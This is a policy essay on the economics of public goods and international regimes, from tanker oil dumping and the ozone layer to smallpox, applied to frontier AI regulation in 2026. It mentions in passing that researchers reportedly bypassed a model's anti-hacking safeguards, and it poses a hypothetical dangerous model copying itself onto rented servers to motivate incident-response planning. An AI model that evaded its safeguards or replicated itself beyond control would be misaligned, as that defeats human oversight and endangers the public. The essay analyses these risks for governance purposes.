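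Countries first tried to limit these discharges. Under MARPOL, a tanker may release at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity on a voyage without cargo, which is less than 7 tons for a ship that would otherwise dump 400. This would have nearly ended the problem if captains had obeyed. But from 1954 to 1978, discharges were three to thirty times the legal limits then in force, according to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

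Captains who illegally dumped oil at sea were hard to catch and prosecute. Aircraft and naval patrols had to spot the oil on the water, and only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute some violations. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could tell that a tanker arriving with clean tanks must have dumped its oil, but their countries often had little to gain from protecting other countries' beaches.

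Tankers dumped oily waste even though handling it carefully could save $17,000 per voyage in recovered oil. This was probably partly because independent tanker owners don't own the oil they carry. Mitchell notes that oil companies supported the limit on dumping because it would force these owners to conserve the companies' cargo.

In 1978 countries agreed to require equipment as well. New tankers had to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never touched the oil. Depending on their age, large tankers had to install either these tanks or a system that washes cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Owners complied almost perfectly, even though the separate tanks cost about $5 million per ship, added $1,500 to each voyage and brought them no financial benefit.

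*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) points out that both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and that shipowners had strong economic reasons to break either, so the difference in compliance must come from the rules themselves. An inspector in any port can see whether a ship has the right tanks, and the port can hold the ship until it no longer threatens the environment. Each day of detention cost an owner about $20,000, far more than typical fines. After 250 days the owner would have lost as much as the tanks cost, and would still need to install them.

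The equipment rule worked by tying a public good, a clean sea that even careless shipowners enjoy, to port access, which countries can deny. As the National Academies explain, a ship that enters a port voluntarily accepts the jurisdiction of the country that runs it. Most shipping countries opposed the rule and agreed to it largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

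The rule did not end oil dumping. Crist (2003), in *Cost Savings Stemming from Non-Compliance with International Environmental Regulations*, cites an estimate that ships still illegally released more than eight times as much oil every year as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled in Alaska in 1989. The largest source was sludge from ships' heavy fuel, which separate ballast tanks do not reduce. In Crist's examples, an owner who let the treatment equipment break down and dumped the waste could save between $50,000 and nearly $400,000 a year. Inspectors can check that the equipment is on board but can't easily tell whether a ship has dumped its sludge.

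Shipowners can also choose where to register their ships and which private body, called a classification society, certifies them. Crist reports that some of these societies are lax in order to keep their clients, much as the pollution auditors in Gujarat were. Port inspections are the main defence against this, but only in countries that carry them out.

### Aviation

ICAO can't ground an airline, but since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether countries whose airlines fly to the United States meet ICAO's standards for supervising them. If a country fails, its airlines can continue their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. In June 2025 the list included 169 airlines, 142 of them because the EU considered their home countries' safety oversight inadequate.

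When a foreign government judges an airline's home regulator as well as the airline itself, even a careful airline has a reason to want that regulator to improve. The United States downgraded India's aviation safety rating in January 2014 and restored it in April 2015, after India had hired more inspectors. Mexico's downgrade lasted longer, from May 2021 to September 2023. During that time, American airlines could open new routes between the two countries, but Mexican airlines could not.

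These restrictions also avoid much of the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone leaves enforcement to someone else. A government that keeps a dangerous airline out protects its own passengers and the people living under the flight path, so it has a reason to act even if no other country does.

However, the restrictions don't affect an airline that flies only within its own country or to neighbours that don't check. The cases of India and Mexico show that governments respond to restrictions, but not how many crashes the restrictions prevented. Flying also became much safer over the same decades in countries that never failed an assessment.

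### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. All countries share one ozone layer, and a kilogram of CFCs does about the same damage wherever it enters the air. About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop using them altogether, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

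The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members. Its members stopped importing CFCs from them, and later certain products containing CFCs. Suppose a country saves $30 million a year by continuing to use CFCs and earns $100 million a year by exporting refrigerators. If members buy a fifth of those refrigerators, staying out costs the country $20 million, less than it saves, so it stays out. If they buy two-fifths, staying out costs $40 million, so it joins. The remaining non-members then lose another market, which makes them more likely to join. Trade restrictions can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each country is better off joining once enough others have.

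The threat wasn't enough for poorer countries. China and India expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy their first refrigerators, and didn't want to pay extra for chemicals to repair damage that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the additional cost of switching. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion of spending.

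The world has phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article that finds most other environmental treaties disappointing. Cheating has occurred, but scientists can detect it by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

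Downs and colleagues doubted that the protocol had changed much. Most of the early cuts came before countries ratified it, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, whom they cite, thought it only wrote down what polluters were already willing to do. Arce and Sandler make the same criticism of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required European countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent from their 1980 levels. On average, its members had made two-thirds of the cut before the treaty was drafted, and Britain, which exported much of its pollution, didn't sign.

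This criticism applies more to the original promise to halve CFCs than to the full phase-out. China and India would hardly have demanded payment for something they already planned to do. Companies may also have made some of the early cuts because they expected the treaty.

### Smallpox

When the WHO stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was killing around two million people a year. Rich countries had eliminated it at home but had to keep vaccinating because travellers could bring it back. The United States was spending about $150 million a year on this in the late 1960s, more than all countries together gave the campaign in international aid over the following decade.

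Each donor to the smallpox eradication campaign would have preferred another to pay. The WHO's members approved the campaign's budget of $2.4 million a year by only two votes. The countries that still had smallpox spent about $200 million of their own, roughly twice what they received in aid. The campaign cost about $300 million in total, which Barrett estimates is less than the world now saves in three months.

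Many countries demanded smallpox vaccination certificates from travellers, which reduced their own risk but did not eliminate the disease or help poor countries vaccinate their villages. The eradication campaign supplied freeze-dried vaccine that could survive the heat and a forked needle that used less vaccine per dose. Its teams traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them. Somalia, the last country with the disease, recorded more than 3,000 cases in 1977. The last natural infection occurred there that October, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

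Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. It had no animal host, its rash made cases easy to recognise, and one dose of a cheap vaccine gave lasting protection. Most importantly, nobody had to keep paying to suppress the disease once it was gone, whereas a chemical plant has to follow its safety rules for as long as it operates.

Laboratories that kept the smallpox virus were the exception. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died of smallpox that probably came from a laboratory in her building. Other laboratories then destroyed or gave up their samples, until officially only one in the United States and one in Russia had any. But in 2014 workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. Help can remove a weakest link only if someone knows about it, and nobody knew about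 these vials.

### Nuclear power

The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Every three years, its members report on the safety of their nuclear plants and answer questions from other members. Members face no penalty for a poor report or for ignoring criticism.

This is close to what Downs and colleagues call the managerial approach to treaties. Its supporters believe that countries rarely break agreements on purpose, and that violations more often happen because a rule is unclear, a government lacks the capacity to carry it out, or circumstances change. They think discussion and technical help work better than punishment, which is expensive and can damage relations.

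The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires members to separate the regulation of nuclear power effectively from its promotion. Some countries have had problems with nuclear safety because they lacked money or expertise, but Japan had plenty of both. Even so, its regulator remained part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, through repeated reviews, until Japan created an independent regulator in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

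After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed changing the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that new plants would have to be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, with older plants upgraded towards the same goal. In 2015 the members failed to agree on this and adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Countries can also stay out of the convention with few consequences. Iran, for example, operated a nuclear power plant for more than a decade without joining.

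The European Union achieved more because countries wanted to join it. It made Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia agree to close eight Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of membership, and promised them about €3.8 billion up to 2020 to help with the cost. All eight had shut by the end of 2009, including two in Lithuania that had supplied most of the country's electricity.

Peer review may have prompted many smaller improvements that are hard to count. Serious accidents are too rare to show its effect, as with American reactors. But the closures were clear changes in behaviour that would have been unlikely without the EU's conditions, and it is difficult to name a comparable result from a review meeting.

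### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and officials did not acknowledge the truth until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

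A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, as Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France do today. No country used this procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. The council voted down Russia's request for an investigation.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of declarations and inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and might expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. In 2022 the members set up a working group to look at verification again, but they had not agreed on a system by the end of 2025. The convention still depends largely on voluntary reports, and for most of its history fewer than half of the members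 submitted one each year.

The American objection had some force, because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a small culture can replace a large stockpile. Chemical weapons are easier to count. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends inspectors to military and industrial sites and restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Its inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. But inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

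Companies that sell made-to-order DNA are a newer weak point, because a customer might use the DNA to build a dangerous virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention and a Security Council resolution together already provide a legal basis for requiring every country to make its suppliers screen orders. Members would only need to make this explicit, but the article says even that is likely to be difficult in the present political climate. It wouldn't be enough for careful countries to refuse to trade with careless suppliers. Those suppliers might lose business, but a terrorist could still order from them, and an epidemic would spread across borders.

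### Learning from famous successes

People designing a new regime, such as one for AI, tend to study the ones that worked, which can mislead them. If 100 treaties included trade penalties and only 10 succeeded, someone who studied only those 10 would conclude that the penalties made them succeed.

High compliance with a treaty can also be misleading. Governments tend to sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, so most countries comply and enforcement seems unnecessary. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals but may still play few wrong notes because it has switched to easier music.

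In one model, two countries agree to cut tariffs and threaten to retaliate if the other cheats. Threatening two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishments, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The history of trade agreements broadly fits this. The old world trade system authorised sanctions only once, and when countries agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators almost automatic.

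Governments reached a consensus on a plan to protect the Mediterranean by removing any meaningful limits on dumping. Members could therefore comply fully without making the sea any cleaner, and pollution increased.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises an analysis of 224 studies of international treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security mostly had no measurable effect, and some may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature under governments' control that seemed to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not, which casts doubt on the Convention on Nuclear Safety because it relies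 on such procedures.

The same review found that treaties negotiated among more countries tended to achieve less, possibly because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. The Montreal Protocol may have avoided this problem by starting with a fairly small group of countries and using trade restrictions and money to bring in the rest.

Some problems are also easier to solve than others, and Mitchell warns in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that a fair comparison of treaties has to allow for this. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes, and smallpox already had a good vaccine. There is no comparably easy way to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. Even if the Biological Weapons Convention had copied the Montreal Protocol's penalties,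 its members would still have struggled to know when to use them.

Even the link between enforcement and success may partly reflect selection, because governments that already intend to comply have less to fear from penalties and may accept them more readily. The comparison between the two tanker rules is more convincing than most of this evidence, since the same countries had accepted both rules and the same shipowners ignored one and obeyed the other.

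## Frontier AI: does the public-goods account fit?

People called AI safety a global public good years before any government regulated frontier AI. They had a good argument about catastrophes, because everyone would share the risk of a pandemic that somebody designed with AI's help. But much of what companies call AI safety is a feature that customers pay for, and the laws in force in late 2026 mostly let developers decide how much safety is enough.

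### From a blog post to Venice

AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, made an early version of the argument by applying Barrett's categories to superintelligent AI. It classed the technical problem of controlling it as a single best effort, like deflecting an asteroid, because one country could solve it for everyone. Sharing the benefits fairly would take mutual restraint, because whoever built the AI would be tempted to keep them. The group thought restraint would be difficult, since countries that feared losing the race would hurry and neglect safety. It hoped for a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons.

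The post deliberately assumed that governments would lead AI development, but companies lead it. A company that discovers a better way to control AI can keep the method to itself.

In September 2024 a group of prominent Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Venice. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces their statement, which declared it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good" because the risks were global. The statement proposed an international body that would get countries to adopt a minimum set of precautions, and suggested making access to markets depend on compliance. The Montreal Protocol and the tanker rules used the same kind of threat successfully. The scientists also wanted independent funds for safety research to grow to a third of all AI research and development, which would be $100 billion a year if the world spent $300 billion. The statement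 named states, philanthropists and companies as possible donors but didn't say how much each should give, so each could still leave the cost to the others.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest analysis of the claim. It finds that people who call AI safety a global public good have meant different things by the phrase. It referred to safety measures in the Venice scientists' declaration, scientific knowledge about AI in another declaration, and the ability to govern AI in a Chinese report. The paper separates the good itself, a world safe from dangerous AI, from the tools for producing it. The good can be fully public even when the tools are scarce or secret, just as everyone benefits from the end of smallpox although each dose of vaccine protected only the person who received it.

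### What worried Blomquist and colleagues

Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Learning to interpret what happens inside a model may help researchers supervise it better, but it may also help them build a more powerful one. Blomquist and colleagues think companies can share such things as testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and plans for handling incidents without this problem. Research on making models reliable or aligning them with human intentions is harder to separate from work that improves capabilities, so governments may refuse to share it with rivals.

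Because safety and capability overlap, companies will do some safety research without a subsidy, an advantage the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose a project costs a company $10 million, earns it $12 million in extra sales, and would be worth $100 million to everyone else if all developers used the results. The company will fund the project itself, but it will probably keep the results secret to protect the sales. No company will pay for a project with the same public benefit and no extra sales, although its results would be easy to share. Governments could therefore fund projects of the second kind and reward companies for publishing the results of the first.

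Blomquist and colleagues also worry that if safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and countries that build frontier AI will feel less responsible. This doesn't follow from the theory, which covers who benefits from a good but not who should pay for it. A government can still apply the polluter-pays principle. The danger is more political, because a developer that wants to do less can point out that everyone else is doing little too.

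Their other reservation concerns poorer countries, which build almost no frontier models but would be affected by the rules. Safety requirements could delay tools those countries want for their development, or make them more expensive. Similar fears in climate negotiations led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries accept heavier duties. The paper expresses doubt that poorer countries can justify waiting for a promised age of abundance if they have no say in the rules now. Paying some of their costs might help, as it did when China and India joined the Montreal Protocol.

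### Sorting the parts of AI safety

Like the regulation of chemical plants, AI safety has several parts, and only some of them are public goods.

| Part | What many can share | What is scarce | Who can be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Findings | Researchers and computing power | Everyone else, while a company keeps its findings secret |
| Evaluations | Test methods and results | Evaluators' time | Anyone, if the results stay private |
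| Model security | A lower risk of attacks with stolen models | Security staff | Nobody |
| Standards | The text | Very little, once somebody has written it | Anyone who can't see a secret or paywalled text |
| Incident response | Warnings and plans | Emergency staff | People outside a group that gets warnings early |

Research findings come closest to a best-shot good, because one breakthrough could serve every developer. Evaluations are different, since each new model needs its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a plan by OpenAI, warns that most of what the plan needs to work doesn't exist yet, including the organisations that would assess models. If a law requires tests but there are too few testers, developers have to wait. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* argues that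 if only three firms qualify as inspectors and every appointment takes nine months, the shortage has the same effect as a ban.

Model security means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from thieves. It resembles a weakest-link good, because a thief needs to steal only one dangerous model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and then lose control of the model. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in the National Law Review, reports that American government evaluators judged one downloadable Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July they judged another comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. If the gap stays that small, guarding a closed model against theft delays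 the spread of its abilities by less than a year. That could still be enough time to fix the software flaws the model could exploit or to stockpile vaccines.

### What customers will pay for

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued for the rival view in September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called for leading developers to slow down together with the government's help, and Sacks told them to go ahead without that help. In a post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI faced enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a serious cyberattack, and that unpredictable models already did worse in the market. He described trading some power for reliability as "just giving customers what they want".

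Companies have a commercial incentive to fix many faults in their AI systems. Suppose a $50 million testing programme would stop AI agents from deleting their users' files, and users would pay $80 million more for agents that don't. The company will run the tests because it gains $30 million by doing so. Now suppose a separate $50 million safeguard would stop a few users from using the agents to attack hospitals, and that the attacks would cost the hospitals $500 million. The attackers won't pay for this safeguard, and honest customers may dislike it because it sometimes refuses harmless requests. The company gains from installing it only if it would otherwise have to compensate the hospitals or lose its reputation.

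Sacks is counting on liability to do this. It could work for an attack like that one, since the largest AI companies are worth far more than $500 million. But the hospitals would have to prove which model the attackers used and that the safeguard would have stopped them. No company could pay for a pandemic, and a downloadable model may have a developer that an American court can't reach. The Trump administration has also proposed limiting liability. In its legislative blueprint of March 2026, it said states shouldn't penalise developers when somebody else uses their product to break the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). If Congress wrote that rule broadly enough, it could block some of the legal claims Sacks relies on.

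Sacks also said that the two companies needed nobody's permission to slow down, because they were the frontier. Olson's theory partly supports him, since two companies are more likely than two hundred to provide a public good voluntarily. But the two companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. If they stopped for a year while their competitors were eight months behind, the competitors would probably pass them, and the most dangerous models would then belong to companies that had never agreed to be careful.

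### Preparing for failure

Most safety policies are meant to prevent a disaster. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies and governments invest too little in responding to one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said which test results would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Their policies contain much less about what they would do together if the safeguards failed.

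Suppose a dangerous model copied itself onto rented servers. Its developer might know how to recognise it, a cloud company could switch the servers off, and a government could warn hospitals and banks. Each would have to pay for its own staff, plans and drills, but the benefit of a quick response would go mainly to people outside these organisations. Mengesha calls this the classic structure of a public good. Companies also have a reason to keep their plans vague, because a precise promise to stop selling a product weakens their position with regulators and competitors.

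Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. Officials could then look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to act. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond. Without a bond, a company could file an impressive plan and ignore it, much as Bayer completed a hazard analysis at its Institute plant without doing it thoroughly.

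Mengesha supports the argument with Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that cooperation collapses when nobody knows where the danger starts. But people in those experiments were trying to prevent a disaster, not recover from one. Mengesha also doesn't estimate how much more anyone should spend. The case for the registry is mostly theoretical, though drills would cost little compared with the harm they might limit.

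Mengesha criticises one existing kind of coordination. Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without similar safeguards. Players in public-goods games also tend to contribute less when others contribute little. A policy like Anthropic's may be sensible for one company, but if every company adopted it, the least careful could lower the standard for all.

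There has been some progress since. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. In November members of the House of Representatives launched a caucus that plans to investigate AI incidents quickly (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Unlike the registry, none of these would let each organisation see the others' plans before a crisis.

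### Five sets of rules

Applying the theory to any safety rule means answering the same four questions. The answers for frontier AI vary a good deal, and the FRONTIER Act in the last row is still a bill.

| Rules | Who sets the level of safety | Who pays | Who checks | Who can stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The law sets duties, but developers largely choose their own limits on risk | Developers, and taxpayers for the regulator | The European Commission | Companies that don't offer models in the EU |
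| California's SB 53 | Developers, in frameworks they must publish | Developers, and taxpayers for enforcement | State officials | Smaller developers |
| US voluntary framework | Nobody in public; the National Security Agency decides which models count | Developers give access, and taxpayers pay for the tests | Federal agencies | Officially, anyone |
| US export controls, June 2026 | The Commerce Department, case by case | The developer and its customers | The Commerce Department | Models that people have already downloaded |
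| FRONTIER Act | Developers, though assessors judge the largest ones' plans | Developers, and taxpayers for the regulator | Private auditors and licensed assessors | Developers below certain sizes |

None of them follows the Samuelson condition, because nobody adds up what the people at risk would pay for a little more safety. Jones attempts something similar in estimating how much to spend, but recommends a budget rather than a standard.

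### Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). A developer with an annual worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. As with aviation and oil tankers, the EU enforces a shared standard by controlling access to something companies want.

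A developer can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market, but Europeans would still suffer from a pandemic that its model helped somebody start. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This exemption makes sense for a product that can hurt only its users, but less sense for a model that thieves could steal from a laboratory or that could escape from one.

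California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state doesn't decide whether a plan is strict enough, so a developer can comply with a lax plan. Still, the law turns a voluntary promise into one the state can enforce. In laboratory experiments, even unenforceable pledges helped groups cooperate.

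The benefits of California's law extend far beyond California, because developers generally build one model for everybody. Ohio's newspapers can report on an incident disclosed in Sacramento at no cost to Ohio. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) likewise expects the way California carries out the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

### The voluntary framework and the Fable shutdown

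In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

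The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their skill at cyberattacks. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses could fall outside the framework. Because the standard is classified, it helps only the developers whom officials choose to tell. Early access to the models is similarly a club good, since the trusted partners can fix their software before everyone else.

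Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and a more widely available model, Fable 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

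If they were right, the shutdown protected almost nobody. When an attacker can get the same help from several models, removing one matters only if the others are harder to get. The government had a reason to act if Fable was more dangerous than the alternatives, but it never published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether it was.

Fable returned on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The company and the department negotiated these terms in private, so other developers couldn't learn from them what would get their own models banned. In late June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for permission to release it widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes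 that the framework is voluntary "in name only" and warns that a president could use it to favour friends and punish critics.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not release it. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

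The Atlantic Council suggests giving the lead in testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that already evaluates frontier models under public agreements. But the centre is short of money and has no power to restrict a model. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can get their models banned. A government that wants both candour and enforcement therefore needs a way to find dangers without relying on voluntary disclosure.

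### Competition with China

Countries may choose weaker rules than they want because they fear falling behind. Blomquist and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government hesitates to spend on safety in case its rivals spend on gaining an advantage. President Trump has argued for lighter regulation by citing the risk of China catching up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Sacks said that different rules in 50 states could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race".

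These statements show how politicians justify lighter rules, but not how much rivalry contributes to those rules. Many of these politicians also opposed regulation for other reasons. And rivalry doesn't always lead to weaker rules. The EU kept its powers, and the US government shut down one of the best American models within two weeks of promising not to require licences. A government that worries about rivals may be most willing to restrict AI when it sees the danger as a threat to national security.

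The shutdown also showed the limits of acting alone. At a summit in June, President Macron of France warned that America would hurt its own AI companies if it could turn off their models overnight. America has no such power over downloadable Chinese models. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework does not cover downloadable models. A strict rule for closed American models may therefore push some users towards models that no rule covers, much as shipowners register their ships in countries with lax inspectors.

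### Should federal law override the states?

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The Senate rejected it almost unanimously, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). That December President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development.

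The argument then moved to the details of a federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft published in June that would have frozen for three years state laws on how developers build AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by the same two members of Congress in July, would stop states from adding their own rules for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the act's Democratic sponsor, now wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. Her party won both houses of Congress in November, but the Republican co-sponsor hasn't agreed to the changes.

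*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a debate held on 1 December. The head of a technology industry association said that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to handle fraud and children's safety. But he opposed freezing state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI".

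Fiefia's division of labour is close to the one Oates proposed for pollution. Risks that cross state lines are a reason for a federal minimum, but not for stopping states from doing more. Overriding state laws without passing a federal standard would remove protection.

A better argument for a federal maximum is that a state can make outsiders pay for its caution. Suppose a rule costs developers $100 million and is worth $60 million to the whole country. A state with 1 percent of the benefits and half a percent of the costs would gain $600,000 and lose $500,000, so it would adopt the rule even though the country would lose a net $40 million.

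California is more likely to make the opposite mistake and regulate too little. It has about 12 percent of the country's people and several of its largest AI developers. If a rule cost $100 million and brought the country $150 million in benefits, Californians would get about $18 million of those benefits. If 30 percent of the cost fell on workers and shareholders in the state, they would lose $30 million, so the state would have reason to reject a rule that was good for the country. The law that companies complain about most therefore comes from a state with an unusually strong reason to be lenient. Conflicting paperwork does add costs, but Congress could reduce them by requiring states to accept a common report.

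### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most advanced models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
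- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Companies would have to improve their safeguards before making their models more capable beyond certain limits.

The plan covers what happens inside a laboratory, which the EU's Act mostly doesn't. Amodei's reason for wanting a law is close to the weakest-link argument. According to InfoCom, he says that even one company can endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments. The race models lead to a similar conclusion about a common rule.

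Acting alone, Anthropic has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it plans to try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. This is roughly the gap that public-goods theory predicts, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build such AI first.

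Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, after it supported California's law, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a response to Amodei's earlier essay, argues that an audit costs a large company and a small one about the same, while liability rises with the harm a product does. A $20 million audit would take 0.1 percent of a company's revenue if it earns $20 billion, but 20 percent if it earns $100 million. An agreement among rivals to release their products more slowly also resembles one a cartel might make, whatever its purpose.

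The charge justifies looking closely at who would benefit, but a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, as oil companies hoped to do from the limits on dumping at sea. Amodei would also keep companies fully liable even if they obeyed the new rules, and would let states set stricter ones. His position on liability answers Townhall's complaint that the earlier essay didn't mention product liability.

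The FRONTIER Act exempts small companies from its most expensive requirement. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed organisation to judge its safety plan. This protects competition but leaves a gap, because a model is no less dangerous when a small company makes it. The executive order bases its threshold on what a model can do, which fits the hazard better. Congress could do the same and use public money to pay for small developers' tests, since the public would get most of the benefit.

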